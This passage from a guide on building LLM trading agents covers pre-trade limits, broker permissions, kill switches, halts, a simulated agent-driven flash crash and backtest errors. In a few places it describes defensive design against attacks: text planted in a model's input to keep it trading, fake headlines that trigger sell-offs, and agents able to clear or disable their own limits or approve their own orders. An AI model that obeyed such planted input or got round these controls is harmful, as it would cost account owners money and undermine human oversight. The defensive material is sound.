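Which control stops the program depends on the bug. If the program bought $10,000 of a new stock every second, neither of the per-stock controls would trigger, but the exposure limit would stop it after ten orders. If it alternately bought and sold $10,000 of the same stock, at one order per second, its exposure would never pass $10,000. With trading costs of 0.1 per cent, it would lose $10 on each order, or $600 a minute. The throttle would stop it after the third purchase, with a loss of about $50, whereas the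 daily loss limit of $2,000 would take three minutes and 20 seconds to stop it.

The daily loss limit would do little against the original bug. Buying $200,000 of stock at a cost of 0.1 per cent loses only $200, so the limit would trigger only after the stock had then fallen 0.9 per cent. By then the position would be 20 times its intended size.

### Account permissions

All of these checks are code that the builder might get wrong, but permissions set at the broker still apply when that code fails. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of the system gets only the access it needs. The model needs to read prices and balances, and the checking program needs to place and cancel orders. Neither needs to withdraw money, change the account's settings or trade in the owner's other accounts. For example, the agents in DX Terminal Pro could exchange tokens but could not withdraw funds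 or change their own settings, according to Barton and colleagues.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires trading firms to identify everyone with critical access to their systems and to keep the number of such people small. The builder of a trading agent should also list the programs and credentials that have critical access.

Even if an agent can't withdraw money, an attacker who can influence its trades could steal from the account by persuading it to buy a thinly traded security that the attacker is selling at an inflated price. The list of authorised instruments and the price collar protect against this, since the prices of heavily traded stocks are hard to distort.

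Segregated capital means giving the agent its own account, which holds only money the owner is prepared to risk. If someone with $100,000 in savings gives the agent a $10,000 cash account, it can lose at most $10,000 on stocks that it buys and holds, whatever bug it has. In the runaway example, a cash account would have stopped the purchases at $100,000 without relying on the program. Wang and Saxena add that the agent's account should never be able to borrow against the owner's main account.

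A model that can run code on the computer that stores the limits and the broker's key may be able to change the limits or send orders directly, so the checking program should run under a separate user account or on a separate machine. Keys can also leak by accident. In their September audit of published code, Wang and Saxena found that one program, FinRobot, passed the text of a failed download to the model, including the secret token in the web address. Another, FinAgent, printed its market-data key on the screen.

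Approval steps can fail in the same way if the agent controls them. The broker tastytrade has an interface where agents test an order to get a token, then return it within 60 seconds to place the order, and the same agent can do both. Approval requests should reach the owner through a channel the agent can't use and show the largest possible loss, and each approval should apply only to the exact order shown.

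### What published agents enforce

Wang and Saxena's September study rated 15 published agent designs on nine measures. Four of these cover behaviour in a crisis: foreseeing a crash, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering. On those four, 39 of the 60 ratings were "no credit" and none were "full credit". Six designs, including FinMem and TradingAgents, earned partial credit for containing losses. FinMem trades more cautiously after a loss but specifies no threshold, and TradingAgents relies on a team of models that discuss risk.

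These ratings are based on the papers' text, so "no credit" means that a paper does not mention the control. They also depend on judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same designs, its ratings differed from those of the two human raters on 53 per cent of judgements, so the difference between no credit and partial credit for any one design is uncertain.

The code audit is firmer evidence. Seven of the 15 designs have an official code release. Wang and Saxena had Claude Sonnet 5.5 examine each release three times, searched separately for order submissions and risk limits, and settled disagreements by reading the code. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or a drawdown limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field the model fills in on a report. FinAgent has code for a stop-loss strategy, but the main program never runs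 it. QuantAgent's release lacks the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

All seven are research prototypes with no code that sends orders to a broker. A program that only prints "buy" or runs a backtest can't lose money, so the missing limits become a fault only when somebody connects the program to a brokerage account and assumes it includes the risk controls described in the paper.

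Systems that can trade do somewhat better. For their options study, Wang and Saxena scored 26 systems, 22 of which can place orders. Ten of the 22 enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model, and in seven more the agent can clear or disable the limit. These results probably overstate how common enforced limits are in the systems people use, because the researchers picked nine little-known projects for their variety of design. Only four of the other 15 systems that can trade enforce such a limit (three of the eight broker interfaces and one of the seven more popular open-source projects). The scores come from public documents and code, so a broker may have safeguards that it does not describe.

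A limit may also exist in the code but never run. The broker Webull's interface includes controls on order value and quantity, but the code that checks options orders does not call them. Two open-source projects each enforce eight safeguards outside the model, more than any other system in the study, but they have few users. One has three stars on GitHub and the other has none.

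## Choosing when to halt and what to do with open positions

A pre-trade limit rejects one bad order at a time. If bad orders keep coming, or the market moves in a way the builder never planned for, the program has to stop trading. The owner should decide beforehand what happens to the shares the program holds.

The mildest response is a halt, or freeze, which stops new orders and leaves open positions as they are. A kill switch also cancels open orders and shuts the program out of the market. The most drastic response is to sell everything. If a freeze turns out to be a mistake, the owner can usually still sell an hour later, but selling at the bottom of a false crash makes the loss permanent.

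### What should trigger a halt

The thresholds below are starting points for a small account. Nobody has tested them as a set.

| Trigger | Example threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Daily loss | 2% of the account | Stop buying until the next day |
| Drawdown | 10% below the account's peak | Stop all trading until the owner has reviewed it |
| Sudden price move | A fall of three standard deviations within a minute | Freeze orders in that stock for ten minutes |
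| Errors | Three rejected orders in a row, or any mismatch with the broker's record | Freeze everything and cancel open orders |
| Stale data | A price older than the permitted age | Freeze orders in the affected stocks |
| Lost monitoring | Three missed signals from the monitoring program | Freeze everything and cancel open purchases |

The drawdown trigger catches slow losses. A program that loses 0.5 per cent every day never reaches a 2 per cent daily limit, but after 20 days the account is down 9.5 per cent.

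The price trigger compares a fall with the stock's normal movement. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, a one-minute fall of three standard deviations is about 0.3 per cent. If returns were normally distributed, a fall that large would occur in about one minute in 740, or once every two trading days. Real prices jump that far more often. A threshold of five standard deviations causes fewer false halts but triggers later.

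A few errors should be enough to trigger a halt. If a broker normally rejects one order in 100, and rejections are independent, the chance that a given three orders in a row are all rejected is one in a million. A single mismatch in the records justifies a halt, because a program with the wrong share count can't size its next order correctly.

A trading program can detect lost monitoring if the monitoring program sends it a short message every 30 seconds. The trading program freezes itself when three messages in a row fail to arrive. Some brokers and exchanges also cancel a client's open orders when the connection drops.

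The example system sends its orders once a day, before the market opens, so it has nothing to freeze at 11 a.m. It needs the loss, error and data triggers, which it can check before each morning's run.

### Why a halt cannot wait for a language model

TradingAgents took more than four minutes per decision in Wang and Saxena's timing test, and markets can fall much faster. On 6 May 2010, futures on the S&P 500 dropped 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), then chairman of the exchange operator CME Group. A rule in ordinary code can compare a price with a threshold and block new orders within milliseconds.

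A faster model could still fail to halt trading if its provider has an outage or an attacker plants text in its input that leads it to continue. Xia and colleagues therefore place kill switches and drawdown triggers outside the model's reasoning loop, and note that research papers rarely describe such controls in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Wang and Saxena found no halt that bypasses the language model in any of the 15 agent designs they rated. QuantAgent comes closest because it can raise an alert when volatility is abnormal, but the alert has to wait for several models to respond.

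Wang and Saxena recommend a separate fast path for shocks, in which a rules engine freezes new orders and cancels non-essential open ones without starting a new round of model reasoning. The model can still request a halt and help explain the incident afterwards, but it should not be able to delay or lift a halt.

### How a kill switch works

Any part of the system can be allowed to start a halt, because a false one usually means missing only a few trades. Only the owner should be able to lift a halt that followed a loss or an error, through a channel the model can't use.

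DXRG recommends a tested kill switch together with the ability to cancel orders and revoke credentials. These actions work best in a fixed order:

1. The checking program stops accepting new orders.
2. The switch cancels open orders, using a key that the trading program doesn't hold.
3. The switch revokes the trading program's own key.
4. The switch fetches the remaining orders and positions from the broker and sends them to the owner.

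If the switch cancelled orders first, a faulty program could replace them just as fast. Revoking the only key first would leave the switch unable to cancel anything. The last step matters because an order can fill while the cancellation is on its way.

A kill switch that cancels every order also removes the stop-losses that protect existing holdings. The builder should label those orders and have the switch keep them, unless the fault that prompted the halt may have affected them too. If a bug has placed ten stop-losses, each for the full holding, they could together sell ten times the shares the account owns.

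EU rules require firms that trade with algorithms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. But Wang and Saxena cite a 2026 survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked either a kill switch for their AI models or a protocol for reporting failures.

### When many programs make the same decision

A small account can sell without moving the price, but if thousands of accounts follow the same rule, their combined selling can cause the price fall that the rule was meant to avoid. The same can happen with the funds that cut their holdings when volatility rises.

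The 2010 Flash Crash shows how ordinary trading rules can reinforce one another. That afternoon a fund manager's program sold S&P 500 futures at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then sold them. Their selling raised trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

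At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic control at CME paused futures trading for five seconds. The pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and CME Group (2010) credits the pause for the rally that followed. The fund manager's program had no such control. It kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

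Other halts made matters worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had their own safety thresholds, and their programs held back when prices crossed them. The stock market ran short of buyers, and some orders filled at a penny a share.

Trading agents can also move together without communicating. On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, though the agents had no way to message one another. Barton and colleagues explain that the agents all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the volume and momentum that later agents saw.

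Selling was clustered too. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades over the 21 days, defining a cascade as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. In the largest, 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN came a median of 9.5 seconds apart. The definition is loose, because the event's 300,000 transactions average about eight per token every ten minutes, so a busy spell could produce ten sales without any imitation.

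The agents were not always on the same side. Barton and colleagues report that 92.9 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the token. But a period with 100 sales and one purchase would count towards that figure. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the common model and prompt from the ordinary attraction of a rising price, since people rush into fashionable tokens too.

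In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents reacting alike could amplify volatility in a crisis. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, and said a human check on every agent action is unlikely to be realistic.

### Wang and Saxena's simulated market

Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to find out how many similar agents it takes to cause a crash. It trades one asset for one hour, in steps of one second. The asset's true value stays at $100, and its price follows

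price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

λ is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004 and rises up to fivefold when the past minute has been volatile. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, which pushes it back up. If someone sells steadily at 200 shares a second, the price settles about $2.50 below $100, where value traders buy 200 shares a second.

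Each agent manages 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, at staggered times. The agents buy and sell as often as GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash did in the 300-share test described earlier. The simulation contains up to 800 agents, and each setting has 50 runs. One of three shocks begins at minute ten.

| Shock | What happens | Fall without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | An unsourced report of an SEC investigation reaches 14 in 15 agents | 0.1% |
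| Sell program | A trader sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | A trader sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 per cent. With DeepSeek agents, the fake headline caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 30 per cent with 150 and 92 per cent with 200. The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents copied.

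Those 300 agents hold 90,000 shares, fewer than the sell program sells, but they sell them within four minutes instead of ten. Each agent sells its whole position in one order. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed near $100 for four minutes after the headline, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The agents' owners lost 5.2 per cent of their holdings on average. An attacker who had sold the stock short before planting the headline would have made money without hacking any agent.

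The agents can also deepen a fall they didn't start. DeepSeek tends to sell when the price drops and its position is losing money. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the sell program became a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs. In the outside crash, the average fall grew from 9.2 per cent to 13.8 per cent with 200 agents, 17.3 per cent with 400 and 23.7 per cent with 800. Luna did not sell on price alone, so its agents had no effect on either shock.

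### What each control did

The freeze in the simulation stops new orders for ten minutes once the price falls by more than three calm-market standard deviations within 60 seconds. The hard limits are the 300-share cap and the 3 per cent loss limit described earlier. Corroboration again means waiting for a second source. The table gives the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
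|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Almost all of the benefit came from the freeze. With hard limits alone, 6 per cent of the headline runs crashed, and adding the limits to the freeze changed none of the averages. Limits would still matter in a decline too gradual to trip a one-minute trigger.

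Faster decisions made the agents more dangerous. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, the outside crash reached 35.9 per cent, but with the freeze and hard limits it was again 9.2 per cent.

#### Halting against selling

The hard limits stop an agent from trading but don't sell its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss that sold each position at the same 3 per cent loss. That stop-loss turned 400 of 450 shocks into price collapses of more than half.

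The first sales pushed other agents past their 3 per cent threshold, and those agents' sales lowered the price further. If all 400 agents sold at once, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48 even at the calm-market impact of $0.0004 a share. The freeze offered little protection because stop-loss orders run on the broker's prices and bypass it, and all 150 outside-crash runs collapsed even with the freeze on.

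#### Exchange pauses

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges adopted Limit Up-Limit Down, a trading pause for single stocks. For large stocks, the price may not move more than 5 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

When Wang and Saxena added this rule, it never paused trading in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still dropped 8.2 per cent. In the outside crash, the rule paused trading about twice per run, but the price still fell 12.9 per cent.

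A separate US rule stops all stock trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, but a crash in one stock does not trigger it. Markets without a central exchange may have no pause. Adrian (2026) told a European Central Bank conference that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets.

#### The cost of false halts

In an hour without a shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. Gemini agents trade more because they buy after small falls, and the freeze stopped them 2.4 times. At ten minutes each, the Gemini halts take up 24 minutes of the hour.

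With a threshold of five standard deviations, the rates fell to 0.2 and 1.5 halts an hour, and the freeze and hard limits together still kept the fall in every shock within 1.5 points of the fall without agents. The halts only slightly reduced the Gemini agents' trading overall. Their activity dropped from 9.8 to 4.1 per cent of their holdings an hour, but it returned to 9.8 per cent when Wang and Saxena raised the position cap from 300 to 600 shares. The 300-share cap had blocked purchases by any agent that still held all its shares.

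### How far the simulation can be trusted

Wang and Saxena changed the settings one at a time, including the noise, the price impact, the number of value traders and the mix of models. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run of every setting except one. In that setting, each agent had its own decision cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, and the market crashed in only 13 per cent of runs. This may be the most realistic setting, because real agents don't share a clock. With 600 agents, the market crashed in 97 per cent of runs in the same setting.

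With 200 agents, the result is much more fragile. The market did not crash in any run when there were twice as many value traders, when the headline reached only half the agents, or when each agent split its sale into four orders.

The agents' behaviour is based on only nine answers from a model in each market situation. To measure the uncertainty, Wang and Saxena resampled those answers 30 times. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the outside crash mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent. The sell-program results varied far more, and with 800 Gemini agents the share of runs that crashed ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The headline result is firmer, because the market crashed as often when Luna made each decision live, in 10,003 separate calls, as it did with the recorded answers.

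The agent counts are also for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena compare that number to about 1 per cent of Robinhood's agentic accounts, which overstates the danger because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, while Robinhood's agentic accounts averaged less than $2,000 in October. The 1,500 agents' $45 million would be about 18 per cent of all the money in those accounts.

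The assumption that the price always returns to the asset's true value favours freezing, because an investor who holds through the crash recovers. Real investors can't count on that. Wang and Saxena did test an 8 per cent fall in the true value itself. Without controls, 400 agents drove the price at least 9.6 per cent below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 points behind investors who held. But in that test, too, the price settled at the new value instead of falling for weeks.

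The value traders in the simulation also never freeze, whereas many buyers did in 2010. With no agents present, halving the number of value traders doubled the outside crash to 18.4 per cent. A freeze that also stops agents from buying could remove some of the buyers that a falling market needs. A builder can reduce this effect by freezing sales in a sudden fall and letting small, already planned purchases through, but the simulation did not test that version.

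### When one investor needs to get out

Everyone in the simulated market does better if all the agents freeze. A single investor with borrowed money may not be able to wait.

Halting a trading program doesn't stop the broker from selling positions bought with borrowed money. US rules let the broker sell once the owner's share falls below 25 per cent of the position's value, and many brokers set a higher minimum. If someone puts in $10,000 and borrows another $10,000 to buy $20,000 of stock, the forced sale at 25 per cent comes when the stock has fallen by a third and the owner has $3,333 left.

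The evidence for early exits comes from single trading accounts. Li, Laryea and Ihlamur (2026), in *Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm*, replayed more than 900 past trades by an automated cryptocurrency system under many exit rules. Tighter loss limits, earlier profit-taking and trailing stops generally did better. A trailing stop follows the price up and sells when it drops back.

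Li and colleagues mixed old and new trades at random instead of testing on the latest ones, because the latest fell in an unusual, war-driven market. Trades from the same episode could therefore appear in both the data used to choose the rule and the data used to test it, which weakens the result. A replay also takes past prices as given, so selling never pushes the price down. That assumption is reasonable for one small account but wrong for 400 accounts with the same stop.

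An investor with borrowed money can compromise by selling just enough to repay the loan and then freezing. If the $20,000 position, half of it bought with a loan, falls 10 per cent to $18,000, selling $10,000 clears the debt and leaves $8,000 invested. A further fall of 20 per cent then costs $1,600 instead of $3,600, and no broker can force a sale. Short positions need an exit plan too, because their losses have no upper limit.

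The example system never borrows and puts at most a tenth of its cash into each purchase, so freezing its open positions during a halt is an acceptable risk. It can still keep the stop-loss recommended earlier, two ATRs below the purchase price. Stops that depend on each stock's volatility and each owner's purchase price are less likely to trigger together than stops set at a uniform 3 per cent.

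A stop-limit order also avoids the worst prices. For a $100 stock with a stop at $96 and a limit of $93, the order sells only at $93 or better, so it won't sell at $50 during a hoax. But if the stock opens at $80 after real bad news, the order doesn't fill, and the owner still holds the shares.

### Restarting

The right length of a pause depends on its cause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that, after 2010, an advisory committee judged that CME's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. A freeze that follows a sudden price move can end automatically, but the condition for restarting should be stricter than the one for stopping. Otherwise a price near the threshold would repeatedly stop and restart the program. For instance, the program could resume after ten minutes only if no one-minute move in the last five minutes has exceeded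 two standard deviations.

Halts that follow a loss, an error or a record mismatch should last until the owner lifts them. DXRG recommends a staged recovery in which the owner reconciles the records, tests the corrected system and then explicitly authorises trading again. Reconciliation comes first because the program may have sent orders that its own log doesn't show.

Wang and Saxena add steps for finding the cause. The owner saves the state of the model and its memory, then replays the day with clean data to see which input produced the bad decision. Anything an agent stored during the incident stays quarantined until someone checks it, so that a false report doesn't influence trades the following week. The program then restarts with smaller positions and stricter confirmation requirements.

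Orders that were pending when the halt began should be deleted, because the model chose them at prices that no longer apply. Restarting must also not reset the day's loss count. If each restart reset a 2 per cent daily limit, an owner who restarted three times in one day could lose about 8 per cent.

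## Testing a system before it trades real money

Limits and halts protect an account only if they work when something goes wrong, and a trading rule should be used with real money only if there is good evidence for it. A builder can test both before launch. The usual evidence for the rule is a backtest, which is easy to run but also easy to get wrong. A backtest also doesn't show what the program does when it loses its connection.

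### From backtest to full size

A cautious builder backtests the system, paper trades it, runs it alongside the live market without sending orders, trades a small sum of real money, and then gradually increases the size.

A backtest takes minutes and can cover crashes that the builder would otherwise wait years to see. It can rule out an idea that would have lost money or suffered an unbearable drawdown. But it assumes how orders are filled and involves no broker, so it can't reveal rejected or duplicate orders. The same strategy can also produce materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtest programs, according to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026).

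In paper trading, the program sends orders at live prices to a simulated-money account. This tests the schedule, data feeds, order format and record-keeping, but the fills are still simulated. DXRG's simulator, for instance, left out the funding payments that holders of perpetual futures normally pay or receive.

A trading program can be tested on live market data without placing trades. It reads the real account through an API key that can't trade and logs each order instead of sending it. This exposes errors that a fresh simulated account hides, such as miscounting a deposit or mishandling a stock the owner already held. Afterwards, the builder can run the backtest over the same days. If its orders differ from the logged ones, either the backtest used information that the live program didn't have or one of the two has a bug.

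Live trading with a small sum shows real fills, fees and rejections, but too small a sum prevents some trades. With $1,000 in cash, the example system's 10 per cent cap allows $100 per purchase, and because the program rounds down to whole shares, it would never buy a stock that costs more than $100.

Increasing the order size shows how much larger orders cost to execute. Wang estimates an order's effect on the price as the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. By this estimate, in a stock with 2 per cent volatility and $10 million of daily trading, a $1,000 order would move the price by 0.02 per cent and a $100,000 order by 0.2 per cent.

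The periods and thresholds below are judgements that nobody has tested as a set.

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | The rule beats simple alternatives after costs, on data that played no part in building it | The result depends on one exact setting, or future data leaked in |
| Paper trading, one month | The records match the broker's every day, and the program has handled every deliberate fault | An order is wrong, missing or duplicated |
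| Alongside the market, one month | The logged orders match a later backtest of the same days | The builder can't explain a difference |
| Small live account, three months | Slippage is no worse than the backtest assumed, and volatility is near its target | A limit fails, or losses pass the drawdown trigger |
| Scaling up, at most doubling each month | Slippage stays within the budget at the new size | Slippage exceeds the budget, or the drawdown trigger halts the program |

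None of the live stages requires a profit, because a few months of profit prove very little. Over 60 trading days, a worthless strategy has a 50 per cent chance of beating the risk-free rate, compared with 60 per cent for a good strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

The program should go back to paper trading after any change to the model, the prompt or the order code. DXRG kept the model version, prompt template and hardware fixed for all 21 days of DX Terminal Pro. Barton and colleagues had prepared with a simulation of 36,651 agents, as well as the tests and prompt revisions described earlier. The median vault still lost about half its money, so good behaviour in testing is not evidence that a system will make a profit.

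### Errors that flatter a backtest

A backtest has look-ahead when it uses information that nobody had at the time of the trade. Using 2026 data, Wang tested a rule that buys for a day after a headline about good results or a raised forecast, and sells short after a bad one. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date and traded at the close, the rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade. When it used each headline's publication time and traded at the next open, the rule lost 0.07 per cent. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which the first version traded on before they existed.

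A builder can test for such leaks with Wang's method, which replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then replays the run. If nothing leaks, everything the agent received up to that day should stay the same. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs, and the test caught all 48 when the chosen days were days the agent traded. When the days were at fixed points in each period, it missed 12. To check the example system, a builder could randomise all data after 3 June 2024 and confirm that every earlier order is unchanged.

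Survivorship bias comes from testing on companies that are known to have done well. The 56 stocks in Wang's benchmark are among today's largest. Equal holdings of them through 2020 returned 40.1 per cent without any agent's decisions, against 17.2 per cent for the S&P 500 fund. A test can avoid this bias by using the list of companies as it stood on the first day of the test and keeping those that later collapsed or left the index.

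Trading costs can also change the conclusion of a test. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks over one year, in which the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them.

Language models add another problem, because their training data may include accounts of the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53 per cent of the time. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering, was 0.69 for 2022 and 0.25 for periods after its training cutoff. Gemini's apparent memory of the 2013 AP hoax is another example of this problem.

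*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) introduces a method that weakens the influence of remembered outcomes on a model's answers. It cut one model's average simulated return in remembered years by 67.1 per cent, the largest reduction among the five models tested. The three larger models' results barely changed in 2025, a period they had not trained on.

Remembering past market outcomes does not always make a model's trading more profitable. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when Wang showed it the real company names, and agents that saw the names mostly held more stock. Hiding names is therefore a poor test of whether a model remembers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a more direct test. It gives the model only a company's name, ticker and a date, and checks whether forecasts look better where recall is stronger. For Llama 3.3 70B, that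 link disappeared after its December 2023 training cutoff. The simplest safeguard is to judge a model only on dates after its cutoff.

Published work often falls short on these points. Xia and colleagues reviewed 80 trading systems and found reports of splitting data by time for 50, trading costs for 47 and some control for survivorship bias for 48. Xu and colleagues applied a stricter standard that required full documentation across all of a paper's experiments, and none of the 18 studies they reviewed met it for timing, model memory, choice of stocks, costs or the selection of settings. Some of the results may still be correct, but the evidence is missing.

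### How much a Sharpe ratio can prove

A backtest's Sharpe ratio is an estimate. For T daily returns that are roughly normal and independent, the standard error of the annual figure is

standard error = √(252 × (1 + s²/2) / (T − 1))

where s is the daily Sharpe ratio, the annual one divided by √252. The s² term is tiny for daily data, so the result is close to the 1 / √(years of data) used earlier for Kelly sizing, and two years give about 0.7. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data for 99.9 per cent confidence that it isn't noise. For 95 per cent confidence it needs about 15.

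This assumes that the builder tested one strategy. A builder who tries 64 versions, say four news thresholds, four averaging periods and four position caps, and reports the best one has also picked the luckiest. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average:

luck = standard error × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

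Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 10, the two z values are 1.28 and 1.79, so the bracket comes to 1.57. With two years of data, luck alone produces a Sharpe ratio of about 1.12. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a standard normal variable is below (observed ratio − ratio from luck) / standard error. Researchers usually want this probability to be at least 95 per cent.

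| Versions tried | Best Sharpe ratio from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio for an observed 1.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 78% |
| 64 | 1.69 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.80 | 43% |

The full formula also lowers the score of strategies with rare, large losses. With many trials and little data, the hurdle becomes very high. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), with 545 trials and 139 test days, the luck figure was 0.26 a day, or more than 4 a year.

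The number of trials depends on how the builder chooses the final version. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. A builder who picks the combination with the best average has chosen among 12 candidates, while one who picks the best single run has chosen among 60. Similar combinations produce similar returns, so together they count as fewer independent trials. A builder should log every version, including the abandoned ones, because nobody can reconstruct the count later.

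### Auditing the example system's results

Pillai and colleagues report that their program turned $100,000 into $235,493 between January 2023 and January 2025. They give a Sharpe ratio of 1.68, a largest drawdown of 15.6 per cent and an average holding period of 5.8 days.

The classifier appears to have trained on part of its test period. Pillai and colleagues describe four years of training followed by two years of backtesting in one place, and a 70/30 split by time in another. A 70/30 split of the six years from 2019 to 2024 falls in about mid-March 2023, so the model would have trained on the first ten weeks of the backtest. If the program dropped the first 200 days of prices, which are needed to calculate the 200-day average, the split would move to about June.

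The classifier's 63 per cent accuracy is also suspicious. If a stock typically moves 1.2 per cent a day in either direction, being right 63 per cent of the time earns (0.63 − 0.37) × 1.2, or 0.31 per cent per stock per day, which compounds to more than 100 per cent a year before costs. An edge that large in the world's most heavily traded stocks is a reason to check for a data leak first.

The paper reports no trading costs. At the end of the test, the program had 70 per cent of its money in stocks. If that was typical, and the average holding period of 5.8 days counts only trading days, the program traded about 61 times the value of the account each year. A cost of 0.1 per cent of the value of each trade would then reduce the two-year return from 135 per cent to about 108 per cent. That would still beat the S&P 500, but the 27-point reduction is half as large as the index's gain over the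 period.

The paper does not explain when or how the researchers chose the 100 stocks. Nvidia, which they name as an example, rose to about nine times its starting price in those two years. Putting 1 per cent of the account into Nvidia at the start and holding it would have added about eight percentage points to the return.

Comparing the full system with a simple rule can't show how much the news filter or any other risk control helped, because the rule lacks all the new parts. The rule is also a weak benchmark, since it returned 8.6 per cent over two years, less than short-term government debt paid, and ended with only 27 per cent of its money in stocks. To measure each control's effect, a builder would remove one control at a time from the full system, keep the dates and costs the same, and compare the drawdowns.

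The market indexes are harder to beat. The paper reports returns of 53.2 per cent for the S&P 500 and 92.1 per cent for the Nasdaq-100, but gives no drawdown or Sharpe ratio for either. The S&P 500's largest fall in the period was about 10 per cent, smaller than the program's 15.6 per cent, so the paper's claim of lower downside risk does not hold against that index. With dividends included, the S&P 500's Sharpe ratio was about 1.4, less than half a standard error below the program's 1.68.

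The program's growth and Sharpe ratio imply a volatility of at least 24 per cent a year, nearly twice that of the S&P 500. An investor who borrowed at government rates to hold the index at that volatility would also have more than doubled their money.

The Sharpe ratio of 1.68 has a standard error of 0.71, which gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.3 to 3.1. The paper does not report how many versions the researchers tried. If they tried ten, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 78 per cent.

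Two years of rising prices are a poor test of risk controls, and a single period can make almost any trading rule look good. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) reports that buying before every earnings announcement earned 0.71 per cent per announcement after costs in 2020 but lost 0.33 per cent in 2026.

The language model's training data probably doesn't overlap with the test period, a common problem in such tests, because FinBERT dates from 2019 and can't have been trained on text from 2023. The study's results don't show that the system fails, but they don't justify skipping paper trading.

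### Live and forward-dated tests of language-model traders

Researchers and startups have moved to live contests because a model can't remember future prices. The startup Nof1 ran the best-known one, Alpha Arena. In its first season, in 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported on four later contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models that traded mainly currencies from April 2026.

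Two other tests compare their results with buy-and-hold. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) reports a live contest result for an agent that combines language models with fixed rules. Wang replays a 2026 period instead of trading live, but that period began after the training cutoffs of three of the models.

| Test | Result | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, 2025 | 4 of 6 models lost money, ChatGPT 63% | Not reported |
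| Alpha Arena, later contests | 6 of 32 results profitable, about a third of the money lost | Not reported |
| HKU Business School, six weeks | From +9.9% (Qwen) to −15.1% (DeepSeek) | Not reported |
| *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, Tesla, 11 May to 26 June 2026 | +13.5% after fees | −14.7% |
| Wang, January to November 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash +6.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5 +7.2%, Llama 3.2 3B −0.6% | +12.1% (S&P 500 fund) |

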